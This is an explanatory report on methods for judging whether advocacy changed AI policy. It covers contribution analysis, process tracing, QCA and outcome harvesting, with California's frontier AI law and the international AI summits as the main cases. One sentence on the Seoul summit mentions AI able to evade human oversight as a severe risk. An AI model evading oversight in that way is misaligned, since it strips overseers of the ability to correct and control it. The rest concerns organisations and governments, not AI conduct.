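# Judging Whether Advocacy Changed AI Policy: Contribution Analysis, Process Tracing and Related Methods

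## What advocacy evaluation asks, and why AI policy tests it

Advocacy evaluation is the study of whether and how advocacy succeeds. Advocacy here means any organised attempt to change what a government, legislature, company or international body decides, including industry lobbying. Evaluators can't rerun the history of a law without a particular campaign, so they rely on documents, interviews and comparisons between cases, and they seldom reach certainty.

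Suppose a state legislature passes a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Within a week, five organisations and two companies have claimed credit. A safety group drafted the text. A digital rights group says it won the clause protecting whistleblowers. A think tank points to a report that the bill's sponsor quoted in committee. A parents' network credits its phone calls, and a trade union credits its talks with the governor. One company says it made the bill workable by negotiating over definitions, and the other says its public endorsement persuaded the governor to sign. A foundation that funded the safety group's work must now decide whether to renew the grant, and all the accounts it hears come from people with a stake in who gets the credit.

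### What a claim of credit amounts to

The foundation might ask how much of the law the safety group produced. This is a question of attribution, which means assigning a change, or a measured share of it, to one cause. The evaluator needs to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the group's work. Perhaps there would have been no law, or the same law a year later, or a law without incident reports. An evaluator of a vaccination programme can estimate the counterfactual from similar villages that the programme did not reach, but the foundation has no second legislature to use as a comparison.

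The more modest contribution claim holds that a named actor's work helped bring about a specific change, along with other causes. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, advise evaluators to track contribution rather than attribution, partly because policy change has too many causes and partly because competing for sole credit can break up a coalition. Their example is a loose alliance of 14 Californian groups working on food and exercise, whose members could all claim a part in what the alliance won. The worry about coalitions is sensible for people who must keep working together, but it doesn't affect whether any particular claim is true.

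The word "contribution" does not justify weaker evidence either, as Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017) insist in a footnote to *Evaluating advocacy*, a working paper for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation. Their definition requires an evaluator to show first that the combined effort worked, and then that a given organisation supplied part of it. It leaves open whether that part made the combined effort more effective. By this standard, all seven claimants in the example might qualify simply by having taken part. That would be of little help to the foundation, which needs to know whether the safety group's part mattered.

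### One necessary part of a package

A stricter sense of contribution comes from philosophy. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considered a house fire that investigators blamed on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. It was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have burned if nothing flammable had been nearby, or if a good sprinkler had been in the right spot. The set was not necessary, because a fire could also have started in another way, such as from an overturned oil stove. Mackie called the short-circuit an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

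In the formal version, let P be the passage of the law and A the safety group's drafting. Let X be everything else that had to hold alongside A, such as a willing sponsor, a governor who wanted some law, and an industry divided over whether to fight. Let Y be all the other routes to passage. Then A is an INUS condition of P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. A caused P if, in addition, A and X were both present and no route in Y that bypasses A was complete in this case. If a second bill with the same duties already had the votes and the governor's promise of a signature, the safety group's claim to have caused the law's passage fails.

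Mackie also allows that a cause may be replaceable. Suppose a university law clinic would have written the text if the safety group had declined. The group still caused the law in Mackie's sense, because the clinic did not in fact write it. But the law would have passed anyway, so the foundation's money made little difference. Since a group can contribute to a law that would have passed without it, a funder has reason to ask about both contribution and counterfactual difference.

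The idea reached evaluation practice through DFID's *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study for what was then the British aid ministry. It argues that most development programmes are contributory causes, meaning that each is a necessary part of a package of causes that is sufficient for the result. To evaluate a campaign to change public budgets, it proposes asking whether the campaign and its circumstances together produced the change, whether that combination was enough, and, most important in the foundation's case, whether the other circumstances would have been enough without the campaign.

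Percentages of credit therefore usually make no sense. If the law needed the draft, the sponsor and the governor's goodwill, it would have failed without any one of them, so each would get 100 per cent of the credit and the total would be 300 per cent. DFID makes the related point that causes which work only in combination may not individually explain even part of the outcome.

Timing also misleads. In the study's example, an assassination triggered the First World War, but only because an arms race and colonial rivalry had created the conditions for it. The company that endorsed the bill in its last week is like that trigger, and reporters will remember it. But a think tank that spent three years persuading legislators that AI developers needed rules at all may have been just as necessary.

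Even a good package may only raise the chance of success. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011. Advocates of health care reform and advocates of a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions both worked for a decade or more, spent heavily and brought in business allies. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt wrote that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". Anyone who judged the two campaigns by their results alone would have drawn confident lessons from a difference that was possibly due to chance.

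### From the claim to something one can check

Evaluators cannot observe whether advocacy was necessary for a result, but they can write down the steps by which it should have produced the result and check whether those steps happened. They call these steps, and the assumptions behind them, a theory of change. The general version that Naeve and colleagues draw for policy campaigns starts with research on the problem and on likely allies and opponents. It continues through coalition building, public and political will, and a legislator who champions the cause, and ends with adoption and implementation. It also rests on assumptions that can fail separately: that the message reaches the right people, that other organisations care enough to spend time on it, that politicians answer in some way to the public, and that the policy itself can work.

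For the safety group, the chain is shorter. The group wrote a draft, the sponsor introduced it, two committees kept its main provisions, and the governor signed it. The middle steps are interim outcomes, which are changes in a decision-maker's actions before the final decision. They are useful because they leave dates and documents, and because an evaluator can look for them during a campaign. But they are poor predictors of the final decision. Teles and Schmitt point out that an early victory can mobilize opponents or let politicians feel they have dealt with the matter.

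The evaluator then considers rival explanations, which are other accounts of why the change happened. Some would rule out the safety group's claim. For example, the sponsor may already have had the text before he met the group. Others can be true alongside it: the company's endorsement may have persuaded the governor to sign a bill that the safety group wrote. DFID recommends looking for rivals at each link in the chain, which is more demanding than writing a single paragraph on "other factors" at the end. A group may have good evidence that it shaped the text but none that it affected the signature. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) treats the theory of change as a model of how an intervention acts as a contributory cause. Mayne's six-step procedure, contribution analysis, is one way to test such a model.

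### Where the methods came from

Few of these tools began with advocacy. John Mayne set out contribution analysis in a 1999 discussion paper for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (listed in the bibliography of *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*). Development agencies took up such ideas because they had a practical problem. DFID had found that experimental and statistical designs suited only a small proportion of its programmes. Political scientists supplied process tracing, which tests a causal account of one case by looking for the evidence each step should have left, and qualitative comparative analysis, which compares cases to find the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome.

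American foundations provided most of the money for applying all this to campaigns. Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, date the start to 2005, when the Annie E. Casey Foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies and the California Endowment began to back the work. The Endowment commissioned an early report from the consultancy Blueprint Research & Design. One problem it addressed was that changing a policy can take many years, while foundations typically make grants for one to three, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The American Evaluation Association gained a group for advocacy and policy change in 2007. Yet of 211 advocacy organisations that answered a survey in 2008, only 25 per cent had evaluated their advocacy, and only 17 per cent had ever worked with an outside evaluator.

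### What AI policy adds

Disputes over credit in AI policy concern several kinds of decision. Frontier AI bills would regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, whom legislators usually identify by training compute, revenue or both. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the more ambitious SB 1047. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law on AI with separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, bring together governments, companies and researchers and produce non-binding declarations and voluntary pledges.

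There are few such decisions: there is one EU AI Act, and the summits happen about once a year. That rules out most experiments, which need many comparable units to sort into groups. Naeve and colleagues searched five databases for evaluations of advocacy that used random assignment or a close statistical substitute. They found 56, on topics such as handwashing and voting, but none examined a campaign to change policy. Older fields have the same problem when a campaign targets a single national law. But a campaign on school food or second-hand smoke can work through many local authorities over decades. In AI, only the bills in American states offer anything similar.

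AI policy also resembles other fields in that many groups claim credit for the same result. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from a careers organisation that recommends this work, credits advocates with "a crucial role" in the Californian and New York laws. The same guide acknowledges that several interest groups may be at work on an issue, "all claiming partial credit", and its account of SB 53 also describes roles for the bill's author, the governor's office, an expert panel and the AI companies. Much of the decisive bargaining over that bill took place between these parties, with developers contesting definitions and scope up to the final hours. Private negotiation is common in other fields too, but it may hide more in AI policy because the companies involved hold much of the technical knowledge that the definitions depend on.

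Opponents also respond to advocates' tactics. Teles and Schmitt recall that flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support but became nearly useless when everybody did it. The fact that a tactic helped pass one AI bill is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next, after the companies have seen it succeed.

Outside shocks are common in every field. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen mention a champion losing office and a news report on diabetes that suddenly makes a health bill passable. In AI, many of the shocks are technical and come from the industry facing regulation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. A group that had been pressing for rules on general-purpose models since 2021 would have seen legislators' interest jump that winter, and an evaluator who simply compared interest before and after would have credited the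 group with an increase that ChatGPT caused. The group might still have mattered if legislators used text it had prepared, but only evidence about the text and who used it could show whether that happened.

AI policy differs most clearly from other policy areas in how new its laws are. Evaluators of an older reform can see whether it lasted. According to Teles and Schmitt, American airline deregulation built up enough support to survive its early opponents, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone. SB 53 is only about a year old, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

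### Three questions that people run together

When an advocate says that a campaign worked, the claim may answer any of these:

1. Did advocacy change the decision?
2. Did the decision change conduct?
3. Did the change in conduct reduce risk?

Funders have long wanted to know more than whether advocacy influenced policy. In Global Family Research Project's *Pioneers in the Field*, a set of interviews with four foundations, Sheri Brady of the W. K. Kellogg Foundation said the foundation wanted to know whether its grantees had informed policy and what those policies did, or were likely to do, for people and communities.

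Each question needs its own counterfactual. Several large AI developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them, so the fact that companies publish them now is poor evidence that the law changed what companies do. An evaluator would have to find something that companies would have left out or dropped without the law. Effects on risk are even harder to judge, because the catastrophes that frontier AI bills aim to prevent are rare or have never happened. A few years without one would look much the same whether or not the law was protecting anyone.

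The methods of advocacy evaluation mainly help answer the first question, and a yes to that question doesn't answer the other two. A campaign can win a law that companies ignore, or one that they obey without any benefit. Thomas Kelly of the Annie E. Casey Foundation complained in the same interviews that funders' discussions did too little to challenge the assumption that all advocacy is good. That assumption is especially hard to defend where the parties disagree about what good policy would be, as they do over AI. A company that gets an audit requirement removed from a bill has changed the decision in the same sense as the safety group that got it added, and claims about either one's influence must meet the same standard of proof.

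## Stating a claim of influence and choosing a method

The digital rights group in the imagined state says it won the clause protecting whistleblowers. Before an evaluator looks for evidence, someone has to decide what would show that the group is wrong. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, argues that a claim is worth testing only if some evidence that might turn up could refute it and some could demonstrate it. The claim that a programme had benefits can't be refuted, because even a disastrous programme probably helped somebody. Until supporters define success, no evidence can demonstrate that a programme was a great success.

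### From a boast to a testable claim

A testable claim names an actor, an activity, a target, a specific change, a date and a mechanism, which is the way the activity produced the change. The group's claim might reach that form in three stages:

1. The digital rights group influenced the AI law.
2. In April, the digital rights group's lobbying led the senate judiciary committee to extend whistleblower protection to contractors.
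3. On 12 March, the group's lawyer sent the committee's staff a draft clause protecting contractors who report safety risks. The staff copied it into an amendment, which the committee adopted on 9 April.

A single meeting would be enough to support the first version. The second is better, but "lobbying" could mean anything from a petition to a dinner, so the evaluator has no specific evidence to look for. With the third, the evaluator can compare the draft with the amendment, check the date of the email and ask the staff where the wording came from. If the amendment already existed on 10 March, the claim is false.

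Befani treats influence on an organisation's strategy in the same way. Her testable version is that the organisation used a named publication to write a particular document, which then fed into a particular section of the strategy. She pairs it with a rival claim of the same form, in which the organisation used somebody else's publication. For the whistleblower clause, the staff might have taken their wording from a draft the trade union circulated in February, or from the state's existing labour code. Broad agreement between the group's draft and the amendment fits all three explanations. Long runs of identical wording would support the group's claim, but only if the other two texts are worded differently.

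Making a claim more precise can make it narrower. Befani advises evaluators to test what they can convincingly demonstrate, even if it covers less than they had hoped. The foundation may then get solid proof that a grantee supplied forty words about contractors, when it wanted to know whether the grantee made the law stronger. The evaluator has to say plainly that the finding covers only the clause. A very specific claim can also fail because of an unimportant detail. If the lawyer sent the draft on 14 March instead of the date claimed, nothing important changes, but if she sent it after the staff had filed the amendment, the claim of influence is wrong. Evaluators can prepare for this by deciding in advance which details the claim depends on.

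### Results other than a new law

The change in the claim may be any of these:

- Passage: the legislature or other body adopts the measure.
- A change in wording: the measure goes ahead with different definitions, duties or exemptions.
- A veto: an executive rejects a measure that the legislature has passed, as California's governor did with SB 1047.
- A delay: the vote, or the date on which duties begin, moves back.
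- A blocked bill: the measure dies before a final vote, or nobody introduces it.
- A weaker defeat: the advocates lose, but the measure that passes harms their cause less than the version they first faced.

Evaluators have tended to neglect defensive results. Stachowiak and Gutierrez observe in *When the Best Offense is a Good Defense* that early work on advocacy evaluation concentrated on how new policies came about, although a win can also mean avoiding a bad policy or keeping an old gain. The evaluators' blog AEA365 gives as examples bills that nobody introduces and bills that fail on the floor. In AI policy, an evaluator who counted only new laws would miss a developer's win when a bill imposing new duties dies, and a safety group's win when Congress drops a preemption bill, which would override state AI laws.

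Defensive claims are also easy to invent, since any group can say that a terrible bill would have appeared without its meetings. The evaluator needs evidence that the threat was real, such as a circulating draft, a named sponsor or a vote count. If a group claims only to have had a harsh provision removed, the evaluator also needs to check whether the provision would otherwise have passed, because legislators sometimes include such provisions so that they can trade them away.

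### Why victories alone mislead

Suppose 40 states each consider an AI bill, and advocates flood legislators with phone calls in 36 of them. Six bills pass, all in states with calls. An evaluator who studies only those six will find phone calls every time and may recommend them to everyone. But 30 of the 36 states with calls rejected their bills. Even if calls made no difference, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that all six bills passed in states with calls.

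Real campaigns probably have a similar imbalance. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Teles and Schmitt wrote that even the best designed and funded initiatives usually fail to achieve their more modest goals, but they gave no count. In a later interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the advocates' preparation supplies the bullet but mostly chance decides when its chamber comes up. He added that "people almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

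Published evidence can have the same bias. Naeve and colleagues thought journals were unlikely to have published many evaluations of campaigns that had no effect or a harmful one, so the evaluations they found probably overrepresent successes. A campaign can also have influence even if it formally fails. The campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the American constitution, but Teles and Schmitt credit it with change through the courts that achieved much of its larger aim.

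### Matching the question to a method

The wording of the claim largely determines which methods could test it. In *Choosing Appropriate Evaluation Methods*, a guide with a spreadsheet covering 15 methods, Befani (2020) argues that no single method is best. Experts scored how well each method answers five questions: how much difference an intervention made, for whom, how and why, with the help of which other factors, and which outcomes people consider most important. Almost no method answered more than three well. The user then checks 25 conditions, such as whether a control group is possible, to see which methods are feasible. The scores depend on who the experts were, and Befani knows of no formal test of how much small changes in the scores would affect the results.

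A method can suit the question and still be impossible to use. Befani warns that people then decide they never cared about the question. She thinks something similar happened to the evaluation profession. Evaluators who believed that only experiments could establish causes persuaded themselves that the average size of an effect was the only interesting thing to know.

Naeve and colleagues discuss two methods that matter for advocacy but are missing from her 15. Outcome harvesting starts from changes that have already happened and works back to the campaign's part in them. In developmental evaluation, an evaluator works alongside a campaign while its strategy is still changing.

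Budget is the hardest criterion to match to a method. Befani found that, except for randomised trials, costs vary too much with how evaluators apply a method for cost ranges to be useful. The fifth column below therefore names each method's main expense.

| Question | Cases | Timing | Access needed | Main expense | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed, and did the campaign play a part? | One campaign with several outcomes | During or after | Staff who know of the changes, and outsiders who can confirm them | Checking each outcome | Outcome harvesting |
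| How and why did the campaign help? | One campaign | Best planned at the start, often done afterwards | Campaign records, allies and critics | Repeated rounds of evidence | Contribution analysis |
| Did this step lead to that decision? | One decision | Afterwards, while records and memories survive | Drafts, dated messages and insiders on several sides | Expert time on a few crucial documents | Process tracing |
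| Which combinations of conditions go with success? | About 5 to 30, including failures | Once the results are known | The same facts about every case | Research on each case | QCA |
| How much difference did a tactic make on average? | Many people, offices or districts | Before the tactic begins | Control over who receives it | Data from both groups | Experiment |
| What should the campaign do next? | One changing strategy | Throughout | A regular place in the campaign's meetings | Months of an evaluator's time | Developmental evaluation |

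Most serious evaluations will need more than one method. For a single law, a sensible order is to start with outcome harvesting, use contribution analysis to set out the steps and find the weakest one, and then apply process tracing to that step. Naeve and colleagues also describe contribution analysis as a starting point for process tracing. For a group of state bills, the evaluator can first use QCA to identify a promising combination of conditions, then trace it through one or two of the cases. When one uncertain step involves many people, an experiment within the larger evaluation can test it, for example by measuring whether emails from constituents change how legislators' offices reply. Developmental evaluation starts before any of these methods, and its dated notes may later be the best record of what the campaign knew and did.

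### The case for judgment over method

In 2011 Teles and Schmitt argued that formal methods mostly don't help in evaluating advocacy. Foundations had sophisticated tools for evaluating clinics and job training, such as controlled experiments, best practices and assessments of a theory of change, but Teles and Schmitt called these "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. A cause can go nowhere for decades and then succeed abruptly, so a missed milestone is weak evidence that the work is failing. Opponents adapt, and because one group's work often benefits another, credit is hard to assign. Advocates have strong incentives to exaggerate their importance, and they may admit difficulties only to people they trust deeply, who are unlikely to include a foundation's hired consultant.

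In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt concluded that advocacy evaluation is a craft of trained judgment, and that the evaluator matters more than the formal qualities of the evaluation. They modelled the evaluator on a foreign intelligence analyst, who combines official reports with insiders' accounts, knows whose claims to discount, and learns something even from lies. They wanted funders to judge organisations' long-term adaptability rather than particular acts of advocacy.

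Evaluators replied in the comments on the Stanford Social Innovation Review website. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute conceded that evaluation can rarely establish precisely who made a change happen. But his team had clients state their assumptions about how change would come, and later checked which were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the article had left out a decade of work on tools made specifically for advocacy. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy described seven reports, covering 13 states, that checked advocates' roles with policymakers, peers and the media.

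Teles and Schmitt made a good point about one of the new resources, a logic model (a diagram linking activities to results) with 43 components from which evaluators could choose freely. They wrote that choosing the components is already a judgment, and that evaluators would do better to admit it. They also complained that the new tools mainly recorded progress and paid too little attention to the forces working against it.

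In the interview with Firetail, a consultancy, Teles described the article as "more of a shield than a sword", meant for people resisting foolish demands from funders. He said he was "not a complete measurement nihilist". He favoured measurement that helps an organisation improve its own work, but worried that it turns into auditing once donors start looking. Schmitt thought the field had absorbed some of the criticism. Firetail calls the article foundational to its thinking and, in its published account, doesn't press either man on whether the original claim about tools was too strong.

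The article's scepticism is too strong for narrow claims. An email, two dated drafts and an honest committee clerk could settle most of the digital rights group's claim about contractors. Without the drafts, even an evaluator with superb political instincts could easily get it wrong. The article did not include process tracing or QCA in its list of tools, although its criticism of theory-of-change assessments covers contribution analysis. Its scepticism is more convincing when a funder wants to know whether a tactic will work again or whether an organisation deserves ten years of support, because no document will settle those questions.

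A funder who relies on judgment alone also has no way to discover that a trusted evaluator is mistaken. Teles and Schmitt say that members of a policy network usually form reasonably accurate views of one another, but they offer no evidence for this and warn in the same passage that competitors judge too harshly and friends too generously. With a structured method, others can at least dispute the evaluator's reasoning. If the evaluator writes that identical wording would be rare without copying, the trade union can challenge this by producing three older bills that contain the same sentence. However, none of the replies described a case in which a formal method had shown a confident insider to be wrong, so the practical value of these methods is plausible but unproven.

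### Who should evaluate

The people who know most about a campaign usually have the most to gain from a favourable finding. The advocate's staff have the emails and remember the meetings. The foundation's programme officer knows the field but may have recommended the grant. An outside consultant has less to defend but depends on the client for a fee and perhaps introductions. Someone who has helped steer a strategy for a year should not also certify that it worked. Naeve and colleagues say that an evaluator embedded in a campaign is not there to make independent assessments.

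Hiring an outside evaluator is not enough to secure independence. Befani describes three ways confirmation bias can affect any evaluator. The evaluator may investigate the client's contacts with an institution more thoroughly than anyone else's, accept an official's testimony too readily because the official is on good terms with the client, or forget a rival publication they once knew about.

To reduce these risks, the evaluator should choose the interviewees, include opponents, put comparable effort into the rival explanations, and be free to publish an unwelcome finding. Befani's guide adds that an evaluation should disclose its funders, any conflicts of interest and how the evaluators managed them. Disclosure matters in AI policy because a safety group, its funder and its evaluator may all know one another, and a consultancy assessing an industry coalition may hope for work from its members.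 A politically connected person can collect the testimony, while someone without ties to either side judges how much it proves.

### When a claim has to wait

Some claims are not ready for evaluation. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* notes that choosing what to evaluate often goes with an evaluability assessment, a check on whether a useful evaluation is possible. Befani's spreadsheet performs a similar check for each method. It separately counts the essential conditions the user cannot meet and those the user is unsure about. A few phone calls may resolve the uncertain ones, while an unmet condition requires a different method or question.

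An evaluator of AI advocacy should stop if the claimants won't say what they changed, if the decision is still open, if the crucial drafts and officials are unavailable, or if all the available evidence fits the main rival explanation equally well. The claim then remains untested, which is different from concluding that the group had no influence. To conclude that, the evaluator would have to search thoroughly for evidence that should exist if the claim were true, and fail to find it.

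If the judiciary committee keeps its files closed until the session ends and its staff won't talk, the foundation can record the claim about contractors as unresolved. It can also set a date to look again and ask the group to preserve its emails and drafts. If the grant comes up for renewal before that date, the foundation will have to decide on other grounds.

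## Recording outcomes, with the AI summits as the case

In outcome harvesting, an evaluator first collects changes in the conduct of governments, companies or other bodies and records each one in a form that others can check, then looks for the campaign's part in it. Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed the method while evaluating charities and networks. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012), a guide for the Ford Foundation, recommends it for advocacy because campaigners can rarely predict which of their efforts will produce results.

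The AI summits are a good case for recording outcomes because several parties claim results from them, and much of what followed was hard to foresee at the start. The summits were held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

### Working backwards from a change

Wilson-Grau and Britt define an outcome as a change in the behaviour, relationships, actions, activities, policies or practices of a person or organisation. A campaign's own briefings and reports don't count, and neither does greater awareness unless somebody acts differently because of it. If a minister comes home from a summit more worried about AI and funds a testing institute, the funding is an outcome but the worry is not.

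Most evaluators start from a plan and check whether the promised results arrived. An evaluator who had used the British organisers' plan for Bletchley as a checklist would have looked for a declaration and found one. They would have had no reason to look at what Naver, a South Korean internet company, published after the next summit, or at the agenda the French government chose for Paris.

Starting from changes can also reveal unwelcome results. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* describes a harvest of 46 outcomes from a project that helped women in Bangladesh's garment factories to organise. The workers gained more than the charity CARE's earlier training had achieved, but the harvest also found that encouraging them to make demands put them at considerable risk.

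A harvest collects only changes that have occurred, so it misses promises that came to nothing. It can therefore mislead in the same way as a study of only those states where AI bills passed. For the summits, an evaluator should also list every promise and find out what became of it.

### The six steps

1. Design. The evaluator and the people who will use the findings agree on a question and on how much detail the answer needs. A funder might ask which changes in government and company conduct since November 2023 the summits helped to bring about.
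2. Gather and draft. The evaluator reads declarations, press releases and company policies, and drafts a statement for each change.
3. Review the drafts with the people involved. Organisers, officials and campaigners correct the drafts and add outcomes that the documents missed. In one draft that Wilson-Grau and Britt reproduce, an organisation claims that its report inspired a new women's fund. The evaluator's notes in the margin ask who created the fund, when and where, and whether the organisation did "something more active" to influence its creation.
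4. Substantiate. People who know about the change but are independent of the claimant confirm or dispute the statement.
5. Analyse. The evaluator sorts the statements, perhaps by year or by type of actor, and uses the patterns to answer the original question.
6. Support use. The evaluator helps the users discuss what to do. Wilson-Grau and Britt think evaluators can rarely recommend a particular action, because they don't know enough about a client's finances and politics.

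The number of outcomes is a poor measure of success. Wilson-Grau and Britt report nearly 200 outcomes from a programme funded by the charity Oxfam Novib, while BetterEvaluation gives more than 300 for what appears to be the same programme. An evaluator could count a summit declaration with 91 endorsers as one outcome or 91.

The design must also specify the change agent, the method's term for the person or organisation that did the influencing. In ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians, the change agent is clearly ControlAI. At a summit, however, several parties try to influence one another. The host governments press companies for promises and other governments for signatures, while advocates press the hosts. The claim "Seoul led companies to publish safety plans" is incomplete because it leaves out the change agent. It could mean that the British and South Korean governments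 persuaded the companies, or that a campaign group persuaded those governments to ask.

### Who signed what

The evaluator needs the primary texts before drafting, because news reports often confuse who promised what. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* correctly lists the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration as 28 countries and the European Union, but then describes the document as a pledge by companies, which made their promises separately.

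| Summit | Text | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU, without China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, and four more by February 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Governments including China, without the US and UK |
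| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

An outcome harvest could easily record, wrongly, that the Chinese state signed at Seoul. Chinese officials attended in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), and a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the corporate commitments. But the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) does not list China among the countries whose leaders are named in its opening.

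The New Delhi totals vary because endorsements kept arriving. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February, then adds Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Two of the 89, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, are organisations.

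### Five model statements

An outcome statement describes who changed what, when and where, and keeps the claimed contribution separate because people may agree that something happened but disagree about why.

The outcome is that the British government launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, at the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023. The claimed contribution is that the prime minister's decision to host the summit gave officials a deadline and an audience for the new institute.

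The dates weaken this claim. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the institute a week before the summit, and it grew out of a taskforce that his government had announced before it announced the summit. Hosting may have sped up or enlarged a plan that already existed. A Treasury official who handled the taskforce's budget could substantiate the claim more independently than the institute's founders. Other countries' institutes need their own outcome statements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, records that the Seoul Declaration called for a wider network of institutes, but this doesn't show that any government founded one as a result.

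> Outcome: In November 2023, governments at Bletchley agreed to support a joint scientific report on AI safety and to nominate experts to its advisory panel.
>
> Claimed contribution: The British government proposed the report and secured the other governments' support.

Good evidence shows that governments followed through. The experts released a draft around the Seoul summit and the first full report in January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) names Liming Zhu of the national science agency as Australia's representative on the panel. He or the officials who chose him could explain how Australia came to take part. Good Ancestors Policy, which campaigns on AI safety in Australia and appears among the contributors, would be a less independent source. The report's existence does not show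 that anyone acted on it, and an official rewriting a rule after reading it would be a separate outcome.

> Outcome: Between 21 May 2024 and March 2025, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI each published its first framework for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models.
>
> Claimed contribution: At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained each company's public promise to publish one before the Paris summit.

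The signed commitments and published documents prove that the companies promised to publish frameworks and that they published them, but not that the promise led them to do so. Former policy staff at these companies could say when work on the frameworks began and what prompted it. Staff at a signatory that published nothing would be just as useful, because they could explain why the same promise didn't lead to publication there.

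The outcome is that governments meeting in Paris in February 2025 adopted a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign, although both had signed the Seoul Declaration. The claimed contribution is that the French government, as host, replaced an agenda centred on safety with a broader one.

The summits' names and texts suggest a lasting change. The name went from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. At Seoul, ministers recognised that AI able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. The New Delhi declaration covers access, skills, energy and growth, and doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". The French organisers probably had some influence, but a new American administration had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and India had its own priorities a year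 later. A Canadian or Japanese negotiator who worked on both the Seoul and Paris texts could say which changes the French proposed. A safety group might record the whole statement as a loss, while a group working on access to AI in poorer countries might record it as a gain.

> Outcome: By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing of their models had not given Britain's institute early access.
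>
> Claimed contribution: The British government publicised a voluntary promise that it had no power to enforce.

The evidence for this negative statement is a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about the missing access, and a spokesperson answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The institute's testers and the companies' release managers could substantiate the statement. The statement needs its date because the institute later tested some models before release.

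The statement describes a broken promise, which may have left things no worse than before. To count the broken promise as harm from the summit, an evaluator would need evidence that the promise made matters worse, for instance by leading ministers to postpone a law. No such evidence has emerged, so the contribution should stay marked as unproven.

### What the Seoul commitments changed

The record for the Seoul statement is unusually complete, so it can be tested more closely. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records three main promises by each company: to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, to define the level of severe risk it would find intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below that level. The deadline was the Paris summit.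 The phrase "where they have not done so already" shows that some signatories had little new to publish.

Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024. MLex (2025) reported four additions on 7 February 2025, three days before Paris: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks what all 20 have published. METR leaves out IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices. By December 2025 the position was this:

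| Signatories | Framework before signing | First framework after signing | No qualifying framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later four | Magic | Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the 20 signatories have frameworks, and a host government could truthfully announce that number. But four of the 12 had a framework before they signed, so signing can account for at most eight. Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework at the Seoul summit, seven later published one.

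Published tallies of the failures differ because they count different things. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to keep at least one part of the promise by the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts only companies that never published and puts the failures at eight of 20, including all three Chinese signatories.

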